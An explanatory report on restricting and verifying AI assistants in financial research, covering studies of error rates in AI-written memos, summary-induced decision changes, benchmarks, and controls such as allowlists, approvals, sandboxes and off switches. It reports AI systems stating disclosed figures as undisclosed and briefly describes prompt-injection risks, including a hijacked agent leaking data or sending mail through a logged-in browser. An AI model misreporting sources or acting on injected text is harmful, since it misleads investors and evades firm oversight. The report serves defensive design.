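# Restricting AI assistants for financial research and verifying what they produce

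## What a financial research assistant does and where its output goes

Financial analysts at banks, funds and research firms study companies and write up their findings to inform decisions about those companies' shares or bonds. An *AI assistant* for this work is a system that uses a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to answer research questions or draft research documents. It can search a company's filings, compute ratios from them and write up the result as a note.

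People commit money based on these notes, some of which contain errors, so firms limit what the assistant can access, mark its output as unchecked, and check drafts before anyone uses them. An unchecked error can reach a client or affect a trade, but too much restriction sends analysts back to copying numbers by hand, which is slow and introduces other errors. How strict a firm needs to be depends largely on what happens to a draft after the model writes it, so it helps to follow one request from beginning to end.

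### The documents behind one quarter

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant for a note on a US company's latest quarter. Public companies in the United States report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The annual report, *Form 10-K*, contains audited financial statements, and the quarterly report, *Form 10-Q*, is shorter. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*, companies file three 10-Qs a year, due within 40 days for larger filers and 45 days for the rest, and the 10-K covers the fourth quarter. An assistant working only from the filings therefore has to calculate fourth-quarter revenue by subtracting the nine-month total from the annual one.

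Companies usually publish their results first in an *earnings release*, a press statement with the headline figures, and discuss them on an *earnings call*, where management takes questions from analysts. The release and the 10-Q may cover the same quarter, but investors do not treat them as interchangeable. CFA Institute, the global association of investment professionals, reports in *Investor Perspectives* that respondents to its survey valued the 10-Q for its structure, detail, auditor involvement, certifications and legal accountability. A note should therefore say which document a figure came from.

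*GAAP* figures follow generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules. *Non-GAAP* figures are the company's own adjusted versions, which typically leave out items that management considers unusual. If a company's operating profit is $100 million after a $30 million restructuring charge, the GAAP figure is $100 million and the adjusted figure may be $130 million. Both can be correct, but a note that compares this year's adjusted figure with last year's GAAP figure can show growth that didn't happen.

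These source documents may become scarcer. The SEC (2026) has proposed letting companies file half-yearly reports on a new Form 10-S in place of the 10-Q. This was still a proposal at the end of October, according to Corso's *PCAOB To Consider Easing Path To Semiannual Reporting* (2026). In *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules on the SEC's pending disclosure proposals in early 2027. In a January 2026 CFA Institute survey of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers, only 32% expected companies to keep reporting quarterly if given the choice, and respondents foresaw more reliance on voluntary disclosures and non-GAAP measures. If companies switched to half-yearly reports, assistants and the people checking their output would have fewer formal filings to work from.

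A *recommendation* is a judgement that investors should buy, hold or sell a security. Analysts at brokers (the *sell side*) publish recommendations for clients, while analysts at funds (the *buy side*) mostly write for colleagues who manage the money.

### From the request to a draft

The assistant gets the documents it writes about through tools. A *tool* is a function that the model can call, such as a filing search, a price feed, a calculator or a file writer. CFA Institute's practical guide *Agentic AI For Finance* explains how this works. The developer gives each tool a name, a short description and a list of inputs. The model picks a tool and outputs the inputs for it, and the firm's own software runs the tool and returns the result. Because the model never accesses the database directly, the firm can put a limit in the software that carries out its requests.

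A *connector* is a link that gives the assistant access to an outside data provider or an internal system. *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (Lucy, 2026) reports the September launch of ChatGPT for Financial Services, which connects data from firms such as PitchBook and Crunchbase to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Anthropic's competing product, Claude for Financial Services, links to market databases and Excel; *AI in Finance* (CFA Institute, 2026) describes it as a layer on top of software that analysts already use. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic proposed. Under this standard, a small server sits in front of an existing data service and presents it in a uniform way, so that a model can look up which requests the service accepts.

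Systems also differ in who sets the order of the steps. In a *workflow*, the developer fixes the order in advance. A workflow for a credit memo, for example, retrieves the latest statements, summarises the key financials, generates a risk table and assembles the memo. An *agent* is an assistant that chooses some of its own steps and calls tools to carry them out. The industry has no settled definition of an agent. Anthropic distinguishes agents from predefined workflows, as the guide notes, while OpenAI distinguishes them only from single calls to a model. The guide recommends using a workflow wherever the developer can write down the exact sequence, and keeping agents for less risky tasks.

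The guide also shows an agent working out whether AT&T can sustain its dividend over the next two years. The agent looks up free cash flow ($27.4 billion) and dividends paid ($14.8 billion) for the past twelve months, and uses a calculator to get a coverage ratio of about 1.85. It then assumes that free cash flow will grow by 2% a year, computes 27.4 × 1.02² ≈ 28.5, divides by an unchanged dividend and gets about 1.93. It answers that the dividend appears sustainable for at least two years.

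An analyst can look up the first two numbers, although free cash flow is a non-GAAP measure that companies compute in more than one way. The model supplied the 2% rate, but the final answer mentions only "forward estimates" without stating it. The omission matters little here, because free cash flow would have to fall by about 46% before it no longer covered the dividend. If the coverage ratio were 1.05, the same unstated assumption could change the answer.

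Some designs add a checking step before the draft comes out. Yang, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, describe a common arrangement in finance with a planner that splits up the task, an executor that runs the tools and a verifier. How much the verifier adds depends on its independence. If the same model wrote and approved the draft, it is still unverified for a reader's purposes, because nothing and nobody independent of the model has compared it with evidence.

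### Reading, drafting and acting

The harm an error can do depends on the authority the firm has given the assistant. An assistant with authority to *read* retrieves documents and answers questions in a chat window. With authority to *draft*, it also produces files that colleagues can open, store and forward. With authority to *act*, it changes something beyond the document by sending a message, updating a record or placing an order.

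A drafting assistant needs only one more tool to place trades. The CFA Institute guide lists one that turns an instruction to rebalance a portfolio into trades through a broker's system. An analyst can correct a wrong figure in a draft in a few minutes, but a wrong order costs money as soon as the market fills it. For this reason the guide suggests that a trader approve each order before the system executes it.

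The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February and March 2026. Its report, *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026), found that 68% used AI for insights and analysis, but only 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. According to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026), far fewer managers had built AI into portfolio construction or trade execution than into research.

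Banks may be moving faster in other parts of the business. In *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, Almazora (2026) reported in July that major US banks were assigning operational work to agents in areas including trading, treasury and wealth management. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can do operational work at a bank without influencing what the bank buys. They suggest that a firm should decide an assistant's authority separately for each tool, whether it builds the agent itself or starts from a vendor's template, such as those Anthropic offers for finance. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, has also addressed agents.

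### Where a summary becomes a conclusion

The finished draft goes to a reader, and from there into an internal memo, a published report or a trade. At some point the summary becomes a conclusion, meaning that someone relies on it without going back to the source, and the software doesn't show when this happens. A portfolio manager who receives a paragraph by email may treat it as a conclusion, even if an analyst with the 10-Q open used the same paragraph as a summary.

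Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) reported in February on a survey by the advisory firm Brunswick Group, in which 46% of institutional investors said they were more likely to skip earnings calls altogether and review AI-generated summaries. Four in ten trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as those from the sell side. Skipping the call is harmless if the investor opens the transcript when something looks odd, but a reader who has only the summary cannot see what it left out.

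It can also happen before any person reads the draft. In the credit-memo workflow above, each step builds on the output of the previous one, so the risk table may be based on the model's summary of the statements instead of the statements. An error in the summary then appears in the table too, and the two seem to confirm each other. Yang and colleagues list such cascading errors among the failures that agent builders must plan for.

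The further the assistant's output travels, the harder it is for a reader to trace a number to its source. A colleague reading an internal memo can ask where a number came from, but a client reading a published report usually relies on the name at the top. *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师* (李, 2026), a commentary in China's *Securities Times*, reports that some analysts at Chinese brokers put AI-generated data and opinions into their reports unchecked. In worse cases, it says, invented policy information and fictitious industry data reached the market under an analyst's signature. Some reports got the timing of policies wrong or cited data that nobody could trace. One commentary is not enough to tell how common this is, but China's securities industry association thought the problem serious enough to bar analysts from directly adopting unchecked AI output.

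An assistant's output can also reach clients through advisers. The Business Times' *JPMorgan’s private bank using AI to make advisers more efficient* (2026) reports that the bank uses AI for investment research and to give advisers faster access to its research and investment views. An adviser may then tell a client a view read in an assistant's answer, which was drawn from a research report based on a filing.

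### Use in 2026

The most detailed figures on research use come from a survey for the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public-company auditors. The survey covered only 100 investors with at least $500 million under management, in May 2026, according to *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026). In the Center's own summary, *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026), 68% reported extensive or moderate use of AI in investment research. A digest by the law firm Cooley, *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, gives the breakdown by task. About 60% regularly used AI on earnings-call transcripts, 46% for financial modelling and projections, and 41% on 10-K and 10-Q filings. The leading uses on company filings were extracting metrics (60%), summarising management's discussion and the risk factors (58%), and comparing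 peers (50%).

The same investors mostly described themselves as careful. Cooley reports that 54% trusted AI-generated insights but verified them, and 33% mostly or completely trusted them. Only 10% gave AI a primary, directing role in decisions, while the Center reports that 40% gave it a limited role or none. These figures are self-reported, and a busy investor may count a quick glance as verification. Market participants interviewed for S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow* said they used AI mostly to summarise research, review documents, find information and monitor markets, and regular users said they still compared its output with established data sources.

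For comparison, a 2024 CFA Institute survey found that 27% of respondents in analytical roles used generative AI to help prepare research reports and 16% used it for industry and company analysis. Use has very probably grown since then, but the two surveys don't measure the growth because their questions and respondents differed.

Regulators' figures are older and broader. The last published UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered all kinds of AI across the financial sector. It found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). The next survey took responses until 31 July 2026 (Whittaker, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* reports that four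 in five financial firms worldwide deploy AI at some level, and that most of the leading uses are in the back office. None of these figures measures how many research notes began as AI drafts.

How much control is practical depends partly on what firms gain from the assistants. In the Mercer survey, 69% of managers cited better operational efficiency, but only 8% reported measurable improvements in investment returns. In the Center for Audit Quality's survey, 67% of respondents said AI had improved their firm's performance. The Mercer figure's restriction to measurable gains may explain part of the gap. If the main benefit is saved time, a control that uses up that time removes the reason for having the assistant.

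### Restriction, labelling and verification

*Restriction* limits the tools, data and permissions that an assistant has. It addresses unauthorised access and action, such as opening a confidential file that the task did not require or sending a draft to a client before anyone has approved it. The usual starting point is *least privilege*, the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. For a research assistant, this often means *read-only access*, which lets it retrieve information but not change, send or execute anything. Restriction is the control most likely to make an assistant useless. Some firms told S&P Global that they have strict approval processes and limit public AI platforms, and interest at these firms can be high while use stays low.

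*Labelling* records whether a document or a single claim has been checked, by whom or what, and against which source. It addresses misplaced reliance, where a reader mistakes an unchecked draft for a checked one. *Verification* addresses wrong claims by having code, another model or a person compare the claims in a draft with evidence.

The AT&T answer shows why a firm cannot rely on just one of the three. Withholding the trading tool keeps the agent from selling the shares based on its own forecast, but does not change the forecast. Labeling the 2% growth rate as the model's own assumption warns the portfolio manager, but does not make the rate more plausible. A check against AT&T's cash-flow statement can confirm or refute the $27.4 billion and the $14.8 billion, but the statement has no entry to compare with the 2% rate, so someone who knows the company has to judge whether it is reasonable.

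## How often research drafts are wrong, and in what ways

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how often short AI-written memos on a company's latest quarter contradicted the company's own documents. Fewer than 2% of individual statements did, but about four in ten memos contained at least one such statement.

### How the researchers checked the memos

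The researchers chose 30 large public companies, three from each of ten sectors, and 12 consecutive quarters from 2023 to 2025. For each of the 360 pairs of company and quarter, they assembled a *source bundle*, the fixed set of documents that a memo had to draw on and that they later used to check it. A typical bundle held the 10-Q or 10-K and the earnings release, plus presentations and call transcripts if the company had published them. It held no news, market prices or analyst reports.

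Four AI systems then wrote one memo per bundle, 1,440 in all. OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) ran as command-line agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash received the whole bundle in a single prompt. All four had the same instructions, which were to write 900 to 1,200 words in seven sections, plus a table of key metrics, with no price targets and no figures from outside the bundle. If the documents did not contain a figure, the system had to write that the company had not disclosed it.

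Software split the memos into 77,272 *claims*, single statements such as a revenue figure or a growth rate. A rule-based program then searched the bundle for evidence on each claim. Before comparing numbers, it checked that the claim and the evidence concerned the same company, period, metric, accounting basis and unit, because a quarterly revenue figure does not contradict an annual one. It recalculated growth rates from the underlying values and looked up claims about causes in the text. Each claim received one of five labels.

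| Label | When the program assigned it | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Matching evidence supports the claim | 43.8% |
| Partially verified | Evidence supports the main statement but not every figure or detail | 35.0% |
| Not applicable | The statement is an opinion or a disclaimer, with no fact to check | 12.4% |
| Unverified | The claim is checkable, but the available evidence does not settle it | 7.4% |
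| Refuted | Matching evidence directly contradicts a material part of the claim | 1.4% |

Luo and colleagues call a claim "unverified" if the program checked it but reached no verdict. The word usually describes a claim that nobody has checked yet.

The 1.4% is a share of everything in the memos, including opinions and claims the program could not settle. Of the 34,941 claims it either verified or refuted, it refuted 1,063, or about 3%.

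### From wrong claims to wrong memos

A portfolio manager receives a whole memo, so the more useful number is the chance that the memo contains at least one refuted claim. Suppose each claim has the same probability *p* of being refuted and a memo contains *n* claims. The chance that a single claim escapes refutation is 1 − *p*. If the claims are independent of one another, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one refuted claim is

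1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The Claude memos averaged 49.8 claims, and the program refuted 1.28% of them. If each claim had the same independent chance of being refuted, about 47% of the memos would contain at least one refuted claim (1 − 0.9872^49.8). The actual share was 40.6%. The Codex memos averaged 63.2 claims, of which 1.77% were refuted, so the same formula gives about 68%, far above the actual 36.9%.

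| System | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim, if errors were independent | Memos with a refuted claim, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

Luo and colleagues present the formula only to explain how a low error rate per claim can coexist with a high error rate per memo. They don't use it for prediction because errors may cluster, and the gap between the last two percentages in each row suggests that they do. Differences in memo length explain little of the gap for Codex. Its memos contained 45 to 80 claims, and even if half had 45 and half had 80, the formula would still predict about 66%.

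Codex's errors were concentrated in a small number of memos. Twenty-five of its 360 memos contained six or more refuted claims. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one memo would have had that many. One likely reason is that a research memo repeats its main figures in the summary, table and conclusion, so a single misreading of a filing can produce three refuted claims.

Because errors cluster in Codex memos, one wrong figure is a good reason to check the rest of the memo. It is a weaker reason with the other systems, whose affected memos usually contained only one or two refuted claims among about fifty. A reader who checks ten claims at random in a fifty-claim memo has a 20% chance of finding the only wrong one. Luo and colleagues note that professionals tend to concentrate their review on the parts where an AI system signals low confidence, but these memos contained no such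 signals.

Small improvements in accuracy per claim would not remove the problem. If errors are again assumed to be independent, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.1% for only 5% of fifty-claim memos to contain an error. That is roughly a twelfth of the rate for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. Paying more for the model made little difference. The researchers estimate that a memo cost about $1.50 to generate with GPT-5.5 and about 4 cents with qwen3.8-flash, but the shares of memos with errors differed by only about four percentage points.

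### The errors themselves

About 73% of the refuted claims gave a wrong value and about 15% a wrong growth calculation. In the remaining 134, the system said the company had not disclosed a figure that was in the bundle. Codex made 132 of these claims. Without them, the program would have refuted 1.19% of Codex's claims, almost the same rate as for the other systems.

The instruction to report missing figures as undisclosed is meant to stop a model from inventing numbers. It may have contributed to Codex's false statements, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude and DeepSeek had the same instruction and made no such errors. These errors are hard to spot by eye, since they leave no odd-looking number in the memo.

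The paper reprints a Codex memo on the retailer Home Depot that shows how much one such error can matter. The memo covers the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, reports that net sales rose 14.1% and takes a "constructive" view of the company. Three of its sections list comparable sales growth as not disclosed, but Home Depot had reported growth of 0.8% in its earnings release. Comparable sales exclude the effect of new and newly acquired stores, so a reader with that figure would have known that very little of the 14.1% came from the existing business.

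The program refuted seven of the memo's 47 claims, and it missed others that look just as wrong. The memo puts the quarter's building materials sales at $52.8 billion, although the company's total sales for the quarter were $39.7 billion. Codex had evidently copied full-year figures for the product lines into a section on the quarter. The program labelled the claim "partially verified" because one of its two numbers matched the source. It also labelled operating cash flow of $19.8 billion "verified" in the table's current-quarter column, although that too appears to be a full-year figure. An analyst could spot another error from the memo alone, because it reports that no listed driver of sales declined directly after reporting that decor sales fell by 0.3%.

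The researchers also asked an investment practitioner to read individual memos from Codex, Claude and DeepSeek closely against their sources. The practitioner's reading produced four recurring patterns:

- **Time.** The memo treats an event from after the quarter as an established fact. Nothing in the bundle contradicts such a claim, so the program tends to label it unverified, and it doesn't count as an error even if the memo's whole outlook depends on it.
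- **Unit.** The source contains the figure, but the memo gets its size or direction wrong, for example by turning a decline into growth.
- **Context.** The model uses the right document but the wrong place in it, for example by swapping two adjacent rows of a table of management's forecasts.
- **Concept.** The memo confuses two measures that the company reports separately, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, so this mistake would make a dividend like AT&T's look safer than it is.

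The researchers did not count how often each pattern occurred, and a single error can fit more than one.

### How far to trust the labels

People reviewed 200 of the refuted claims, 50 from each system, and agreed with the program on 188 (94%). Most disagreements concerned the reporting period, the definition of the metric, or evidence that was relevant but too weak to contradict the claim. If 6% of all refutations are false alarms, removing them would lower the share of affected memos by only about two percentage points.

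The opposite mistake, where the program accepts a wrong claim, is harder to rule out. Luo and colleagues sampled 500 claims that the program had labeled verified. Reviewers checked 22 that an automatic screen had flagged and another 120 chosen at random from the rest. The published text has unfilled placeholders where it should report how many of these labels were wrong, so the error rate among verified claims is unknown. Even a rate of 1% would add about 340 wrong claims to the 1,063 that the program found. The Home Depot cash-flow figure suggests that the true rate isn't zero, and the researchers also saw the program check a quarterly figure against full-year evidence.

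The study also does not grade errors by importance. A memo counts as affected whether it contains a small mismatch in sales per square foot or a wrong profit figure. The study therefore treats a refuted claim as a reason to check the memo, not as proof that the memo would mislead anyone.

The conditions were in some ways easier than an analyst's daily work. Every system received the correct documents for the quarter, but an assistant that runs its own searches can also open the wrong filing. All 30 companies were large, and every system used the same prompt.

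### Benchmark scores for newer models

Nobody has yet repeated the memo study with the models released since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the best available comparison comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), models answer questions pitched at a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. They can search filings and the web, use a calculator and look up share prices. In the final ranking, from October 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, but OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra reached only 53.5%.

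The company has since replaced the test with version 2.1. Claude Fable 5.2 appears to lead on the new version with 69.5%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6%, according to Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), updated on 25 November. The index doesn't label its columns of individual results, so these figures assume that the columns follow the order of the published formula.

In version 2, Vals AI graded answers against weighted checks that experts had drawn from each correct answer. The experts marked some checks as dealbreakers, facts without which the answer is useless. An answer that failed a dealbreaker scored zero, and any other answer earned partial credit for the checks it passed. Three language models did the grading, each from a developer whose models were also being tested. Vals AI also reports a stricter score that counts only answers that passed every check. The best model's result on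 that measure is listed as 55.8% in one part of the page and 50.9% in another.

Scores by question type are more useful to a research firm than the overall score. The best model in each category scored 84.8% on earnings analysis and 81.8% on general calculations from filings, but 52.0% on comparing valuations across companies and 34.5% on financial modelling. These results suggest a firm can rely on an assistant more for extracting figures from a filing than for building a valuation from them.

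An answer on the benchmark loses points for leaving out a detail that a skilled analyst would include, so a score of 65% does not mean that 35% of a model's statements are false. Luo and colleagues counted only contradictions, which is how GPT-5.5 could score about 52% on the benchmark and still have fewer than 2% of its claims refuted. The benchmark's questions also each have a single correct answer, whereas an analyst writing a note has to decide which questions to address.

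Scores from different versions of a test are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) in May, with 64.4%. It scored 51.5% on version 2 because the questions were harder and the grading was stricter. Anthropic cited the 64.4% in *Agents for financial services*, the announcement of its agent templates for finance, to show that Opus 4.7 led the industry. It also wrote there that users review and approve the agents' work before it goes to a client.

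A few benchmarks grade complete reports. On Deep FinResearch Bench, professional analysts averaged 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and AI agents averaged 2.31, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide from AllMind, a vendor in this market. Luo and colleagues mention that the leading systems earned less than half of the available credit on FinanceGym, where experts define what a good report must contain.

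### Accurate summaries that change the recommendation

A summary can also mislead when every figure in it is correct. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model makes the same investment recommendation when it reads an AI summary instead of the original. The test used 300 sections of management's discussion and analysis (MD&A, the part of a filing where managers explain the results) and 297 earnings-call transcripts. All were from the first three quarters of fiscal 2025 and came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies.

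One model compressed each document into bullet points about 4% as long as the original. A separate *decision model* then read either the full document or the summary, and assigned probabilities to a bearish, neutral and bullish view of the share (roughly sell, hold and buy). The researchers averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable view as the decision. They called it a *flip* when the summary and the full document led to different decisions.

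Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so some decisions would change even without a summary. To measure how many, the researchers had the decision model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the full documents again. Its decision changed for 11.0% of the MD&A sections and 8.8% of the calls. When it read summaries by GPT-5.4-mini instead, its decision changed for 33.0% and 23.9%. With a second decision model, Claude Haiku 4.5, summarising changed 29.9% and 25.9% of decisions. Averaged over both models, rereading changed 7.0% of decisions on MD&A sections and 5.7% on calls, while summarising changed 31.5% and 24.9%.

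Flips alone can exaggerate or hide a change, so Lee and colleagues also measured how far the probabilities moved. Their measure, *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. Suppose the full document leads to 20% bearish, 30% neutral and 50% bullish, and the summary leads to 20%, 45% and 35%. The distance is ½ × (0 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, and the decision flips from bullish to neutral. For the MD&A sections, the average distance was 0.078 when Gemini reread the full text and 0.172 when it read the summary. A typical flip may therefore reflect a moderate shift between two close options rather than a reversal from buy to sell.

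Missing context explains part of the effect. The researchers split the documents into single facts and separated headline results from the facts that qualify them, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting trends. Qualifying facts made up 25% of the MD&A sections but only 9% of the summaries. Adding the missing context back to summaries that had caused a flip restored the original decision in 37% of the MD&A cases, compared with 16% to 19% for adding boilerplate or random facts from the same filing. The difference was smaller on earnings calls, at 33% against 19% to 27%. Because even random additions reversed some flips, only part of the 37% is due to context.

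The decision also depended on which model wrote the summary. When two of the four models tested summarised the same document, their summaries led to the same decision only about three-quarters of the time. Some models' summaries pushed the decision towards bearish and others towards bullish.

A better prompt removed much of the problem for filings. When the researchers told the model to keep the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point, within the same number of bullets, Gemini's flips on MD&A sections fell from 33.0% to 21.3%. The cost of processing the whole set rose only from $6.69 to $8.06. On calls, the rate fell only from 23.9% to 22.2%. Using an agent to compare summaries from two models and check their disagreements against the source lowered the rates to 20.3% on MD&A sections and 18.5% on calls, but the improvement over the better prompt was not statistically significant.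 In a smaller test, flips stayed well above the rereading rate even when summaries were lengthened to 40 bullet points.

These results show that summaries change decisions, but not whether the decisions get worse. Nobody knows the correct recommendation for each share, and the researchers compared decisions with one another, not with later returns. They did run one test against returns, in a commercial forecasting product. Ordinary summaries made the forecasts worse than the full documents did, and summaries from the two-model method made them 8.3% better on the product's measure of forecast quality. The researchers withheld the absolute results for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was in practice.

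Both decision models were also small and cheap, and no human analysts took part. A larger model might decide more consistently, and an analyst who knows the company might notice that a summary lacks the usual caveat. The study most closely resembles an automated workflow, like the credit-memo example, in which one model's summary becomes the next model's input and nobody reads the full document in between.

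### Errors that reach readers outside the firm

Some wrong output has already reached the public, as in the Chinese brokers' reports that the *Securities Times* criticised. Investors also see AI summaries in ordinary web searches. According to the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, The New York Times tested the AI Overviews on Google's search page and found 85% of the answers accurate with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Of the correct answers, 56% had no source or an irrelevant one, so readers could not have confirmed them by following the link. The test covered Google's search summaries in general, and error rates for summaries of company results may be higher or lower.

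The newsletter gives investors an inaccurate account of the study by Lee and colleagues. It describes the flips as changes from buy to sell or from sell to buy, but the researchers also counted changes from buy to hold. It also treats the roughly 10% of decisions that changed on rereading as wrong recommendations, although the experiment measured only whether the model gave the same answer again. Nothing suggests that AI wrote the piece. A reader could find both mistakes only by opening the original paper.

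## Limiting the tools the assistant can use

Restricting an assistant's tools limits the damage that a misread filing or a hostile document can cause. An assistant that can only search filings and save drafts cannot email a wrong note to a client, whatever text its model produces. But restriction can also add errors, because a model without a calculator or a price feed has to produce the number itself. A firm therefore has to decide whether each tool is worth its risk.

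### Instructions and software limits

A firm can restrict an assistant's actions in two ways. It can write an instruction into the *system prompt*, the standing text that the model receives with every request, or it can remove the ability from the software that carries out the model's commands. If the system prompt says never to send email but the email tool is still connected, the assistant is unlikely to send an email, but it may still do so if it misunderstands a request. If the firm never connected the tool, no email is sent even if the model outputs a command to send one.

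How well an instruction works also depends on the model. In the memo study by Luo and colleagues, Codex often misapplied the instruction to report missing figures as undisclosed, while Claude and DeepSeek never did. A firm that relies on an instruction has to retest it whenever it changes models.

Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, combined both methods in a prototype research assistant for company filings. A small open model, Mistral-7B, writes the answers. Its prompt contains five rules, including to copy numbers exactly and to give no investment advice. Separate code then compares every number in the draft with results that a Python program computed. If the draft contains any other number, the code rejects the draft and asks the model to try once more. If the second draft also fails, the code fills in a template instead. The prompt rule makes invented numbers less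 likely, and the code stops any that remain from reaching the reader.

A limit in code fails when the test that triggers it misclassifies a request. The prototype refuses requests for investment advice before any agent runs, but its early keyword filter also refused questions about "share buybacks", apparently because the word contains "buy". When the researchers had Mistral-7B classify 60 questions, it caught only four of the eight that asked for advice and wrongly flagged four of the other 52. Removing a tool avoids this problem because the software has nothing to classify.

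### From an allowlist to an off switch

Most firms that apply least privilege start with an *allowlist*, a list of the tools and connectors the assistant may use, with everything else switched off. Anthropic's Earnings Reviewer, the finance template closest to equity research, works this way. *Earnings Reviewer Cookbook*, a third party's guide in Thai, shows its configuration, which switches off the standard set of tools and then switches on three for opening, searching and finding files. The configuration adds connectors to only two data providers, FactSet and Daloopa.

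The core plugin in the same collection is much broader. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026), it has eleven data connectors, which all the other plugins share. An analyst who writes earnings notes is unlikely to need all eleven, so a firm that installs the plugin should remove some. An allowlist blocks tools that nobody considered, but the assistant can still misuse the permitted ones, for example by searching for the wrong company. The choice of connectors also determines which confidential data the assistant can reach.

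A *read-only default* lets an assistant read data but not change it unless a user approves. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the example of Claude Code, a coding agent that can read files in its working folder without asking but needs approval to modify anything. A research assistant with the same default could read a firm's earnings estimates but not overwrite them without approval.

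Read-only access can still leak information. To open a web page, the assistant sends a request to an outside server, and that request can contain text from a confidential document. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) recommends routing all outgoing traffic through a checkpoint that the assistant cannot reconfigure and that permits only destinations the firm has chosen. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, considers this the strongest control against prompt injection. Even an attacker who gains control of the assistant then has nowhere to send the data, unless one of the permitted destinations is unsafe.

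A single connector often bundles harmless and risky actions, so firms also set permissions per tool or action. Clinton describes settings that let an administrator allow an email connector to draft messages but not send them, or to search but not delete. He also warns that agents with a browser or a command line are harder to contain. If the assistant can operate a browser in which the analyst is already logged in to the mail system, it can still send a message even after "send" is removed from the email connector.

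Some write actions are useful but risky enough to need approval. *Permission policies* describes three settings for tools that run on Anthropic's servers. A call can run automatically, wait for the user's approval, or go to the server, which decides whether to run it, deny it or ask the user. According to the Japanese edition, built-in tools run automatically by default, and connectors wait for approval.

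According to this documentation, the settings do not cover custom tools that run in a firm's own software, so an order-entry tool the firm built itself would need its own approval step. A changed setting applies only to sessions that start afterwards, so tightening a permission does not affect an agent that is already running. Requiring approval prevents writes that nobody has seen, but it does not prevent careless approvals, which become more likely as people receive more requests.

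*Limits on running time and volume* reduce the damage from repeated errors. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes how the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated a dormant trading program that lacked safety limits in August 2012. The firm lost $440 million within 45 minutes. That program was conventional software, but an agent that calls tools in a loop can fail in the same way. For a research assistant, a firm might cap the minutes, tool calls or files per request. The cap has to leave room for legitimate large jobs, such as updating fifty companies on a busy earnings day, and it does not prevent a single wrong action within the limit.

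Firms also keep *credentials and logs* out of the agent's reach. A credential is a password or digital key that gives access to a system. In the design Clinton describes, the agent runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated, temporary computing environment that holds no credentials. When the agent calls a connector, a program outside the sandbox adds the credential to the request. An attacker who controls the agent therefore cannot steal the credential, but can still use the connector through the agent until the session ends.

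Logs should record each tool call with its inputs, its result and the user behind it. If the agent could edit them, investigators could not trust them after an incident. Logs do not stop an action, and they shorten an incident only if a person or a program reads them promptly.

The last control is an *off switch*. Anthropic's version disables every connector for all users at once, including those with active sessions. Clinton advises firms to prepare narrower steps too, such as removing access for one group or disabling only the write actions of one connector. Sultan Meghji, a consultant and former official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, similarly told American Banker that firms should first slow the agent down, then restrict it, then require human approval, and only then stop it completely. Stopping an agent while it is processing payments can itself cause an incident. A research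 assistant is easier to switch off because analysts can go back to opening the filings themselves, though switching it off does not recall drafts that colleagues have already forwarded.

Banks seem unsure of their readiness to shut down AI systems. The software and information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals where their bank was least prepared for AI risks. About 34% chose shutdown procedures and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline figure, that 72% of banks lack both capabilities, comes from adding these together. The survey didn't measure that, since a bank may have working shutdown procedures even if they are its weakest area.

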